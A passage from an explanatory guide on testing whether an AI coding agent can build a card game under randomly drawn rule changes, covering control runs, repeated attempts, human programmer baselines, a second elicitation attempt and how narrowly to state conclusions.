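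If both fail, the test can't show whether the agent can handle new rules, because it couldn't build the game even under the old ones. The five runs of the original request help explain the failures. If those runs succeed, the agent depends heavily on the original wording, which is a serious weakness. If they fail too, the demonstration may have been a lucky or selected run, the developer may have given unrecorded help, or the test may have been set up incorrectly.

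If the agent passes some requests and fails others, the tester should check whether the failures have something in common. For example, the agent might pass every change to the dealing and scoring but fail every change to the order of turns. That would be useful to know, but the tester noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and with ten changes a pattern can easily appear by chance. The tester should draw new changes to the order of turns and see whether the agent fails those too.

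Running each request five times also helps separate consistent failures from occasional ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. By contrast, in one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis, GPT-6 Astra succeeded either on all three attempts at a task or on none. Retrying makes sense after an occasional failure but is unlikely to fix a consistent one.

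### Before concluding that an ability is absent

If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs on the controls but only 55% on the changed rules, the tester needs a human baseline before concluding that it can't adapt. Experienced programmers should get the same requests, with the same chance to run and correct their programs. No programmer should build both games in a pair, because practice on one would help with the other.

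The important comparison is how far each group's success rate falls. If the programmers' rate falls from 95% to 60%, the same 35-point drop as the agent's, the new rules are probably harder for everyone. If it falls only to 90%, the agent has a weakness that the programmers don't share. Mitchell describes a study with Martha Lewis that found such a gap on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When the researchers reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did substantially worse.

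Testers also need to make a second attempt to elicit the ability from the agent. Someone experienced with the model might give it a larger budget, a better scaffold or a way to see the game on screen. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

The person improving the set-up should practise on rule changes outside the original ten, and the tester should then draw ten new ones. Otherwise the improved instructions might contain hints about the rules being tested. The tester should also use the improved set-up for the controls, since they may benefit just as much. The number of set-ups to try should be decided beforehand, because trying them until one works biases the result towards success.

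If the agent passes on the second attempt, it has the ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense. But a buyer who uses the first set-up will still get games that don't work, so the tester should report both results. If the agent fails again while the programmers succeed, the tester has good evidence of a gap in the agent's ability to handle this kind of rule change.

### State the conclusion no more broadly than the test

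If the agent passes every test, the tester could write: "With this model and scaffold and no human help, the agent built a working game for each of the ten rule changes we drew at random from our list." The report should include the list and the result of every request. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that total scores alone can hide faulty questions and shortcuts. Two agents that each pass six of ten changes may have failed different ones, and a reader can see this only from the separate results.

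The guidelines for randomised trials recommend treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. So for the card game, the tester should repeat at least part of the test if the developer replaces the model or changes the scaffold.

The clinic owner would learn more by running the same kind of test on booking systems. The owner could list situations that have come up at the clinic, such as a patient who cancels one appointment in a series of six, or a doctor who is away every other Friday. The agent would then build a small booking system for each of ten situations drawn at random from the list, and for each of ten controls that describe an ordinary week. The test should use made-up patient records so that a failure can't cause anyone to miss an appointment.
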